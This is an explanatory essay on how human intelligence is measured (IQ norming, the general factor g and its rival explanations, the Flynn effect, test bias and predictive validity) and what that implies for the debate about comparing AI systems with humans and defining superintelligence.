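# Measuring Differences in Intelligence and What They Mean for the Debate about Superintelligent AI

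## What is being measured and what is in dispute

Psychologists have measured differences in mental ability between people since the early twentieth century, mostly with tests scored as an intelligence quotient, or IQ. A separate literature covers superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of cognitive work. Researchers in both fields describe minds as more or less intelligent, but they do not always mean the same thing by it, and they disagree about how much studying human differences helps in understanding machines. Much of the disagreement is about what it would mean to call one mind more intelligent than another, or to say by how much.

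In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes a diagram he drew of intelligence as a horizontal line. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Einstein close together, and the line continues to the right past Einstein. Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because, he argues, any two humans share a brain design, down to the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, while a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from both. Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the list of parts supports his spacing less than it seems to. At a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram: "I think Einstein should be way off on the right."

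The objection accepted the order of the points but disputed the gaps between them, and the line has no units that could settle how far apart the points should be. If distance means difference in brain design, Yudkowsky's spacing looks about right. If it means the range of physics problems each can solve, the village idiot belongs beside the chimpanzee, and Hofstadter has the stronger argument.

Warnings about superintelligence assume that intelligence comes in degrees and that it can extend beyond the human range. In a 1965 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and could therefore design still better machines. But the best-known research on degrees of intelligence is IQ research, whose political history, including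 its early ties to eugenics, remains contested.

### Two meanings of intelligence

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) recounts a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions of intelligence. The most important distinction for the debate about AI is between whatever makes some people do better than others on mental tests and the general ability to reach goals, which nearly all humans share and which a machine might have.

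Stating the test-based meaning exactly requires some statistics. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely people's standing on one measure follows their standing on another. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between the two scores, and +1 means that one score determines the other exactly. At 0.5, people who score one SD above average on one test score, on average, half an SD above average on the other, though individual scores vary considerably around that figure.

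Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles, memory span and arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor, or g, is the statistical dimension that best summarises the pattern. Psychologists extract it by factor analysis, a family of methods that explain many correlated scores by a few unobserved dimensions.

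g describes differences between people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of its importance, thought it was a mistake to regard g as a psychological process. Discovering g requires comparing people, whereas Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory in the nineteenth century by studying only himself. If everyone had the same abilities, there would be no g to find, although people could still reason, plan and learn languages as well as before.

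A single machine could be intelligent in the goal-reaching sense even if there were no population to compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats intelligence as a capacity to reach goals by using information, and calls it more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers. When people ask whether an AI system could run a company or take over a country, they are usually asking about this capacity. A theory of why one person outscores another need not explain it. Similarly, differences in tyre pressure may explain why some cars of one model outrun others without explaining how the engine works.

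The separation is not complete, however. Jensen also held that some general property of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons or the speed of conduction, must underlie the correlations. In a 2020 study that Gignac and Szodorai discuss, Schmiedek and colleagues looked for a common dimension within individuals. Over six months, 101 people took nine tests of working memory, processing speed and episodic memory on 100 occasions, and the researchers examined how each person's results varied between occasions. The abilities still tended to rise and fall together, though the correlations were weaker than those across people. The sample was small and the tests covered a narrow range of abilities, so this is modest evidence that g reflects something in how a mind works. Even a firm result would concern human minds and would not show whether a machine's abilities are correlated in the same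 way.

### Ranks, units and the IQ scale

A ranking gives only an order. The finishing order of a marathon shows who came first and second, but not whether the gap between them was a tenth of a second or ten minutes. The Celsius scale has equal units, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. A scale of length has both equal units and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another. "Twice as hot" does not make sense in Celsius because the scale has no true zero.

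IQ is much closer to a ranking than to a scale with equal units because of the way psychologists construct it. They give a test to a large sample of people, the norm group, and find what share of that group scored below a given result. They then convert that rank into the position it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. Someone who outscores about 84 per cent of the group is one SD above average and receives 115. The formula is IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of SDs above or below the average. The conversion produces the bell shape, whatever the shape of the underlying ability may be. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, test publishers would draw up new norms and the average IQ would again be 100.

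On a perfect bell curve, each IQ corresponds to a degree of rarity:

| IQ | SDs above average | Share of people above | People above, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 4 billion |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
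| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

The table ends at an IQ of about 195 because IQ is defined by rank, and a rank among eight billion people can't define a higher score. An "IQ of 900" would lie more than 53 SDs above average, a rarity of roughly one in 10<sup>620</sup>, while the observable universe holds only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. No rank corresponds to that score, so the phrase has no meaning, even as a description of a machine whose cleverness is hard to imagine.

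Actual tests stop at much lower scores. According to RIOT IQ's *what does an iq of 165 mean*, a test vendor's guide, the current Wechsler test for adults reports overall scores only from 40 to 160. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group for the Wechsler children's test reached 150 on any composite score. With so few people scoring that high, a publisher has little basis for distinguishing 155 from 165.

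Even in the middle of the range, it is doubtful that IQ points are equal units. The encyclopedia article *IQ classification* quotes a textbook by the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, who notes that many specialists, including Jensen, treat IQ as having equal intervals. He finds it far from obvious that the difference between 100 and 110 equals the difference between 150 and 160. On the cautious reading, an IQ of 130 means only that a person ranks in about the top 2.5 per cent of people of the same age. A rank can still predict a great deal, so IQ is useful, but nobody can extend a ranking past the highest-ranked human to measure how much more intelligent a machine is.

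The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), made a related point with an imaginary AI that has an IQ of 6,455. The score would give little idea of what the system could do, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose routines that solve test puzzles with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that programmers have built systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems. The paper adds that general-purpose models are trained on so much data that it is hard to rule out overlap with the tests, so their scores may rise with the amount of data even if the ability the tests are meant to detect does not.

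Both worries stem from how tests get their meaning. *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI, describes these tests as calibrated on a defined human population, and it calls treating a model's score as strong evidence of a human-like trait an "ontological error". In people, a score on matrix puzzles helps predict vocabulary and arithmetic scores because of the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. Researchers need to show that these correlations also hold for language models before drawing the same inferences from a model's score.

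In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose grading tasks instead of test-takers. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, the question's level is L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten would answer correctly is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. They grade 18 kinds of capability and knowledge separately and estimate the base for each. Since no one has tested a sample of the whole world, they use a language model to adjust existing test results for age, schooling, forgetting and other differences between the people tested and the world's population.

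They do not object to a unit that rests on convention. The founders of the metric system chose to base the metre on the distance from the pole to the equator, and lengths are still real. The proposal has a clear advantage over IQ because a machine can be placed on the scale by the tasks it solves, without belonging to the population. But the scale still measures how rare success is among humans, and equal steps in rarity need not match equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Human success rates also reach a limit again, a little below level 10 in base 10, where one person in eight billion succeeds. Beyond that, researchers would have to judge difficulty from the content of the tasks.

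### Realism and pluralism

The dispute over whether a common scale of intelligence could exist is partly philosophical. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the opposing positions realist and pluralist.

Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single capacity by which one can in principle compare all systems. On this view, a dolphin, a person and a language model are different implementations of the same capacity, and they differ in how close they come to making the best possible use of their resources. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence is many capacities with no common scale. Each capacity makes sense only for a particular kind of agent in a particular environment, so there can be no general ranking of minds.

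A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This works extremely well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter. Pluralists conclude that no navigator is best in general. Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists think that problem exists only in the analyst's description. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the pluralist position has a drawback. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

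Realists and pluralists are also divided in the old argument about g, which realists treat as a unified capacity and pluralists as a convenient summary. Some researchers may combine the two positions, believing that a single process underlies all intelligence but testing each domain separately because no usable universal measure exists. Others may accept g as a solid finding about humans but doubt that anything similar spans species or machines. Oldenburg and colleagues trace disagreements about AI risk to the same divide, with realists more inclined to worry about superintelligence and pluralists about particular uses of AI.

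The technology writer Kevin Kelly, as described in The New Atlantis, draws the strongest pluralist conclusion, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully for a similar view. To produce one number for general intelligence, someone has to list the types of task, weight them and combine the results. Model X might give a system a score of 3.56 while an equally plausible Model Y gives it a very different one, and no fact about the world favours X over Y.

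This is a good argument against a precise score, but some comparisons are still meaningful. If one system does better than another at every task on the list, it is ahead under any sensible weighting, and only the size of its lead depends on the weighting chosen. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, is close to that case, because it requires a large lead in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to remain uneven across tasks, combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. That is a prediction about what engineers will build, and it could turn out false even if intelligence has no single scale.

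### Three separate claims

Arguments about intelligence often involve three claims: that differences in intelligence can be measured, that they have large practical effects, and that they change what we morally owe a being. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others, though arguments often treat them as if they must all be true or all be false.

A difference in ability can be large and precisely measured without having much effect on anything else. The typical adult can repeat back about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who could repeat back 106 after some 600 hours of practice, but other research they cite found that training in digit span did not improve even memory for letters. We need evidence about people's lives to tell whether differences in IQ matter more than this.

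Differences in intelligence can have large effects even when there is no good way to measure them. No agreed scale covers both humans and chimpanzees, yet human decisions determine how much forest wild chimpanzees have left, and human cognitive abilities are a large part of the reason. An AI system could likewise gain a decisive advantage over people before they agree on how to measure its intelligence.

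The moral claim is about moral status, which a being has if its interests count in their own right. This claim does not follow from the other two. A parent may know which of two children learns faster, and expect this to affect their careers, without thinking that the slower child's pain counts for less. Some philosophers hold that reasoning ability itself bears on moral status. Others think it matters only as a sign of something else, such as sentience, the capacity to feel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that this sign may be unreliable in AI systems, which could be highly intelligent without the properties that accompany intelligence in humans and other animals.

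## Test batteries: what human intelligence scores measure

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He explained each mark as the sum of a general ability, which every subject requires, and an ability specific to that subject. If general ability is all that English and mathematics share, then among pupils of equal general ability, those who are better at English should be no better at mathematics. Spearman's own data fitted this prediction well, but larger collections of tests contradicted it, because they contained clusters of closely correlated tests that a single shared ability cannot explain. Vocabulary and reading comprehension belong to one cluster, and mental rotation and spatial navigation belong to another.

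In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven independent "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number facility and spatial visualisation. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) recounts that Thurstone's theory also failed because the abilities turned out to correlate with one another, which brought back the general factor at a higher level.

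Most psychologists now use a hierarchy that combines the two ideas. Its best-known version comes from John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets for a 1993 book. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span, are at the bottom. About ten broad abilities are above them, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned) and processing speed. The general factor, g, is at the top and accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a paper mainly about AI models, puts g's usual share of the variance in human test scores (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread) at 40 to 60 per cent. Since g doesn't account for about half the variance, two people with the same IQ can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

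### A worked example

Suppose that a group of people take four tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. We rescale each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The simplest relative of factor analysis, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the four scores that has the largest variance, on condition that the squared weights add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, ½. The variance of the weighted sum is then

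¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.4) = 2.2.

The 4 comes from the tests' own variances, and the 12 counts each of the six pairs twice. The result is the eigenvalue of the first component. For four tests that all correlate at 0.4, it simplifies to 1 + 3(0.4) = 2.2. Dividing this by the total variance of 4 gives 0.55, so the first component explains 55 per cent of the variance.

The share of variance that psychologists report for g depends partly on their method and on how many tests they used. In principal component analysis, the first component of four completely uncorrelated tests would still explain 25 per cent of the variance. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the first component explains 55 per cent with four tests but only 46 per cent with ten, where the eigenvalue is 1 + 9(0.4) = 4.6. Factor analysis in the strict sense, which sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test, gives 40 per cent for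 both of these correlated sets.

### Does the arithmetic guarantee a general factor?

We could do this calculation without knowing what the tests were about. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that g is a summary of a table of correlations, and that psychologists had mistaken it for something in the brain. Gould also had political objections to intelligence testing, but this criticism doesn't depend on them.

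The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the charge more precise in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). If all the correlations in a table are positive, a general factor with positive links to every test must appear, as a matter of algebra. To show how large this factor can be, Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no underlying cause, and extracted a single factor. Over a thousand repetitions, the factor explained 47 per cent of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, the average was 29 per cent. So if g explains a large share of the variance, that mostly just means the correlations are large.

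Shalizi also claimed that mental tests correlate because psychologists design them to. A pseudonymous blogger called Dalliard, who holds that differences in IQ are largely genetic, disputes this in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, citing batteries whose designers rejected a general factor. The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and meant users to interpret nine separate abilities. All 29 subtests still correlated positively, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73, and when Carroll reanalysed the data, g accounted for 59 per cent of the tests' shared variance. J. P. Guilford, who believed there were as many as 160 separate abilities, reported that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. But he had tested mostly university students, and correlations shrink when people in a sample have similar ability. A later reanalysis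 corrected for this and other distortions and found only positive correlations.

The examples refute the claim that the positive manifold results from how the tests are designed, so it is a fact about people. But they don't affect Shalizi's main argument, which is that once the correlations are positive, finding a general factor is no further evidence that they have a single cause. Dalliard also points out that g is heritable and is associated with features of the brain. But Shalizi shows that if many separate processes are each partly heritable, their sum is heritable too, so we can't tell from heritability how many causes there are.

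A better reason to take g seriously is that it hardly depends on the choice of tests. For *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave 436 adults three batteries containing 42 tests in total. Different psychologists had developed the batteries from different ideas about which abilities matter. One emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, and another visual patterns. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery, and the three correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Most of the participants were twins who had grown up apart, or their spouses and relatives, and their average IQ was well above 100. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

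These near-perfect correlations are between factors, which a statistical model estimates after removing whatever is specific to each test or group of tests. Actual IQ scores from two different batteries correlate less strongly, typically at about 0.8 according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, so a person can easily get noticeably different scores on two good batteries.

### Thomson's many small processes

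The psychologist Godfrey Thomson, a persistent critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that a general factor could appear in test scores without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small processes, and being good at one makes a person no more or less likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random 400 of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 400 work.

Any two tests will share some processes by chance, and the expected number is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 160. Since each test involves 400 processes, the shared ones make up 160/400 of its variance, and the expected correlation between the tests is 0.4. In general, if two tests require proportions p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of the processes, the expected correlation is √(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>). Four such tests would produce the worked example's table of correlations, with the same eigenvalue of 2.2 and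 the same 55 per cent of the variance, even though nobody in this imaginary population has a general ability that works as a unit.

Shalizi simulated a version of the model with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. A single factor explained 48 per cent of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. He concedes that the model fits a single factor too well, because data from real batteries fail that statistical test. A realistic version would need abilities that cluster, so that verbal tests share more of them with each other than with spatial tests.

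It may be impossible to distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's statistically. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) calls the two statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Even the agreement between batteries doesn't separate them. If all tests require random samples from one pool of processes, tests from different batteries correlate as strongly as tests from the same battery, so the batteries' general factors should agree almost perfectly under Thomson's model too. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, last updated 2025), a set of notes by Shalizi, suggests a possible test based on geometry. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat surface within the space of possible scores, and Thomson's model may not. Shalizi warns that he may have missed something.

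Evidence from outside the correlation tables is more informative, though it counts against both Thomson's theory and g. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must involve many of the same processes, but the two tasks correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Arthur Jensen, who defended g, thought that Thomson's theory could not explain this. He also noted that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another that normally correlates with it, which should not happen if the two share many processes. Kovacs and Conway use similar cases to argue against a single general ability, since damage to such an ability should lower scores on every kind of test.

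Jensen's own view, that g reflects some property of the whole brain, avoids that difficulty. He compared the brain's abilities to electric motors that run off one battery. As the battery runs down, all the motors slow together, but one can break without affecting the rest. Nobody has identified a property that explains enough of the variance in g. The condition of the brain's white matter, the long fibres that connect its regions, is a promising candidate, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only about 10 per cent.

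Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives a different reply to Thomson, arguing that his model does contain a general ability. On this view, the pool of processes that can contribute to any test is general intelligence divided into parts. Tredoux is right that each person in the model has a total across all the processes, and that we could rank people by it. But improving one process would not improve the others, and the total, though real, is not itself one of the processes.

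### Mutualism: abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), explain the correlations by what happens during childhood. They compare mental abilities to the parts of a lake's ecosystem. A lake with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish because these parts support one another, so biologists would not assume a single underlying cause. Mental abilities may also support one another. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and those strategies help the child use that memory more effectively.

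The model adapts an equation that biologists use for populations. Each ability x<sub>i</sub> grows towards a limit set by its own resources K<sub>i</sub>, such as the size of the neural system involved, and gets a boost from every other ability:

dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>

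Here a<sub>i</sub> is the speed of growth, and M<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when an ability equals its own resources plus the help it receives, or x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's 16 resources independently, so that good resources for memory said nothing about resources for language. With no help between abilities, adult scores did not correlate. With every M<sub>ij</sub> set to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The algebra shows why. With these numbers, each ability ends up at

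x<sub>i</sub> = (K<sub>i</sub> + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 resources) / 1.05.

The sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so it makes them positively correlated across people. When the researchers made abilities of the same kind strengthen each other more (0.08) than abilities of different kinds (0.02), they got four broad factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

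Under mutualism, no single quantity in the brain or the genes corresponds to g, and two people can reach the same high level of g by different routes, one from unusually good resources for memory and the other from unusually good resources for language. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that looking for such a quantity would be useless. The simulations show only that mutual help is enough to produce the correlations. The value of 0.05 is arbitrary, and other evidence has to establish how much abilities help each other grow.

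### Process overlap: a shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's but is more specific about which processes the tests share. They point to executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Almost every test requires some of these, whatever its content, while verbal or spatial processes matter only for tests of that kind.

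In Thomson's model, strengths and weaknesses add up, so a strength can make up for a weakness. In process overlap theory, a person has to meet each kind of demand separately, and the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Suppose someone has a 0.9 chance of meeting the executive demands of a spatial puzzle. Raising their chance of meeting its spatial demands from 0.5 to 0.9 raises their chance of solving it from 0.45 to 0.81. For someone whose chance of meeting the executive demands is only 0.3, the same improvement raises the chance of solving it from 0.15 to 0.27. Differences in specific skills therefore affect performance less when executive processes are weak, so the theory implies that different tests should correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive processes. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why the strength of the positive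 manifold differs between populations.

They support the theory with experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch from then on. People who scored more than one SD below average on a reasoning test almost all ignored the sign, while people above the average almost never did. Those who ignored it had understood the instruction but failed to keep acting on it. They could still state the rule correctly afterwards, and they performed normally when the experimenters pointed out their errors after each trial.

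On this account, g is a formative variable, a number that summarises several things without causing them. Socioeconomic status is another example, since it combines income, education and occupation but doesn't cause them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore describe IQ as an index of specific abilities, and they say that citing g as the reason for the correlations gives an "illusion of explanation". Not everyone sees the theory as a rival to g. One published reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

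Vocabulary scores are hard to explain with process overlap theory. Knowing what a word means takes little concentration, so the theory implies that vocabulary tests should correlate less strongly with g than hard reasoning puzzles do. But Johnson and colleagues found that their three vocabulary tests correlated with g at 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, the best-known reasoning puzzles, correlated at 0.67. This pattern is common, though it seems to contradict another finding, that fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g and is sometimes indistinguishable from it.

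In *More than "just 1 g"?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) think that any single reasoning test captures only part of fluid reasoning, whereas a vocabulary test is a good sample of everything a person has learned and retained. This plausibly explains the pattern. They also propose two general factors, a causal one linked to reasoning and a weaker, formative one linked to knowledge. This proposal is more speculative, and their evidence for the weaker factor comes mainly from their own reanalysis of four genetic studies.

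### When scores change

Average performance on intelligence tests rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. The rise varied widely between tests. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on reasoning puzzles such as Raven's, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Average IQs don't show the rise because publishers keep updating the norms used to calculate them.

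If a single general ability had risen, scores should have gone up most on the tests most closely linked to it, such as vocabulary. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared generations in five datasets and found that increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure could not fully explain the gains. Part of the rise was specific to particular tests, perhaps because later generations were more used to abstract puzzles and multiple-choice questions. IQ can therefore be a good guide to rank within a generation even if scores from different generations are not comparable. The rise must be largely environmental, since genes change too slowly to explain it. In Norway, where the scores of military conscripts rose and later fell, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both trends also appeared between older and younger brothers.

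Schooling also raises scores. People with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing graduates with early leavers would mislead. In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that reduce this problem. Some adjusted for earlier test scores, some used changes in the legal leaving age, and some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. An extra year of schooling raised IQ by about one to five points, depending on the kind of study. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had earlier analysed data from Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70. A model in which education improved specific skills fitted those data better than one in which it improved g.

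A person's IQ score can therefore change with circumstances. The effect of schooling fits easily with mutualism, because education could improve some abilities directly and, through them, improve others. It is also consistent with the view that g is a property of the whole brain, if schooling improves specific abilities rather than g itself.

### Whether tests work alike across groups

A test can be accurate within each of two groups and still give a misleading comparison between them. To check individual questions for bias, psychologists match people from the two groups on their overall scores and see whether they are equally likely to answer a given question correctly. A vocabulary question about sailing, for example, may be harder for children who live inland than their other answers would suggest. Publishers can then remove or replace it. This method cannot detect the problem if every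 question is unfair to one group to the same extent, because the overall scores used for matching are then unfair as well.

A test can be biased even if the same score predicts the same later results in both groups, though people often argue otherwise. Shalizi, drawing on work by the psychologist Roger Millsap, explains why. Suppose that two groups differ in ability, with averages of 100 and 90, and that 80 per cent of the variance in scores within each group reflects real ability and the rest is chance. A person who scores 110 has probably had some good luck, so the best estimate of their ability is between 110 and their group's average. It is 108 for a member of the first group and 106 for a member of the second. A perfectly fair test would thus make slightly different predictions for two people with the same score. If the groups differ in ability and the predictions are identical, there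 is reason to suspect that the test does not measure the groups in the same way.

Researchers have to test directly whether scores have the same relation to the underlying abilities in each group, and the answer varies with the test and the groups. In 2010, for example, Wicherts and Conor Dolan reanalysed results from a Dutch children's test. An earlier study had found little bias against ethnic minorities, but it had not checked whether children of equal ability got equal subtest scores. When Wicherts and Dolan checked, they found severe bias.

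### Stable ranks

Intelligence tests rank people dependably within one generation and one population. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not due to chance, and one way to estimate it is to give people the same test twice. Johnson and colleagues list reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.94 for the parts of the adult Wechsler test they used. A total score is more reliable than its parts because errors partly cancel. At a reliability of 0.95, the typical error in an IQ score is 15 × √(1 − 0.95), or a little over three points, so a measured score of 120 usually means a true score between about 113 and 127.

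People's rank order also changes slowly over a lifetime. About half of the variance in scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. That is a correlation of roughly 0.7, so childhood scores help predict scores in old age, though many people still move a long way up or down.

Thomson helped to produce some of the evidence for this stability as the statistician in charge of a survey that tested Scottish schoolchildren in 1932. His one-room research group in Edinburgh also sent out more than a million tests in a single year, as Ian Deary recounts in *An intelligent Scotland*. He argued for decades that g was a mathematical phenomenon and not a psychological one. This view was compatible with his testing work, because tests can rank pupils consistently whether the cause is one general ability, a thousand small ones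 or abilities that helped each other to grow. We therefore can't infer the cause from the ranking.

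## Follow-up studies: what score differences predict in people's lives

A test can rank people consistently and still predict little about their lives. To find out how much it predicts, researchers record people's scores and compare them with outcomes years later, such as exam results, pay, illness and death. The correlation between the scores and a later outcome is called the test's predictive validity.

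A correlation is easier to judge as odds. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship with correlation r, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people also has the better outcome is

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The chance is 50 per cent when r is 0, the same as a coin toss, and 100 per cent when r is 1.

### Childhood scores and adult lives

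School results have the closest link to test scores. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues reported on more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national exams at 16. A general factor from the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the exams. Test scores explained about 59 per cent of the variance in mathematics results, but only 18 per cent in art and design.

The link between test scores and life outcomes is weaker for outcomes that depend on more than ability. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis combined studies that tested people when they were young and recorded their education, occupation and income as adults.

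| Outcome | Correlation with earlier test score | Chance that the higher scorer is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results at 16 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Level of education | 0.56 | 69% |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 64% |
| Income | 0.20 | 56% |

Scores also predict how long people live. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 16 studies with over a million participants, Catherine Calvin and colleagues found that people who scored one SD higher in youth had a 24 per cent lower risk of dying during the follow-up period. Calvin's group later traced about 65,000 Scots who had taken the same test at age 11 in 1947. By 2015, scoring one SD higher was associated with a 25 per cent lower risk of death from coronary heart disease, an 18 per cent lower risk from smoking-related cancers, and only a 4 per cent lower risk from other cancers. The difference between the two kinds of cancer suggests that smoking is part of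 the explanation.

### How well do scores predict job performance?

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51, which was the standard figure for two decades. It came from Hunter's earlier analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service had used in hundreds of studies comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' ratings. The average correlation in the studies Hunter used was 0.28, and two corrections raised it to 0.51.

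Hunter first corrected for errors in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise weakens any correlation with test scores. Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, so he divided the observed correlation of 0.28 by √0.60 to get 0.36.

The second was for restricted range. Suppose an employer tests all applicants and hires the top half. The low scorers never start work, so nobody sees how they would have performed. Among the people hired, the SD of test scores is only 0.60 of what it was among the applicants, and the correlation with performance is lower too. The standard formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants is

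R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the applicants' SD divided by the employees' SD. Hunter used a U of about 1.5. With r = 0.36, the formula gives 0.50, close to the published 0.51.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) accepted the formula but rejected Hunter's value for U. Most of the workers in these studies had been hired before they took the test, so employers had not used the scores to choose them. Hiring by interview, for example, narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also score well on tests. The highest correlation the researchers found between an ability test and another hiring method was about 0.50. At that level, the SD of employees' scores is still at least 0.90 of the applicants', unless the employer hires fewer than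 one applicant in ten. A U of 1.5 would require a correlation of 0.80 or more.

Sackett and colleagues had no trustworthy value for U, so they corrected only for errors in the ratings. They also added studies from Europe and included jobs of every level of complexity, whereas Schmidt and Hunter's figure came from jobs of medium complexity. Their weighted average was 0.31. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recall that one reviewer of the paper asked, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago".

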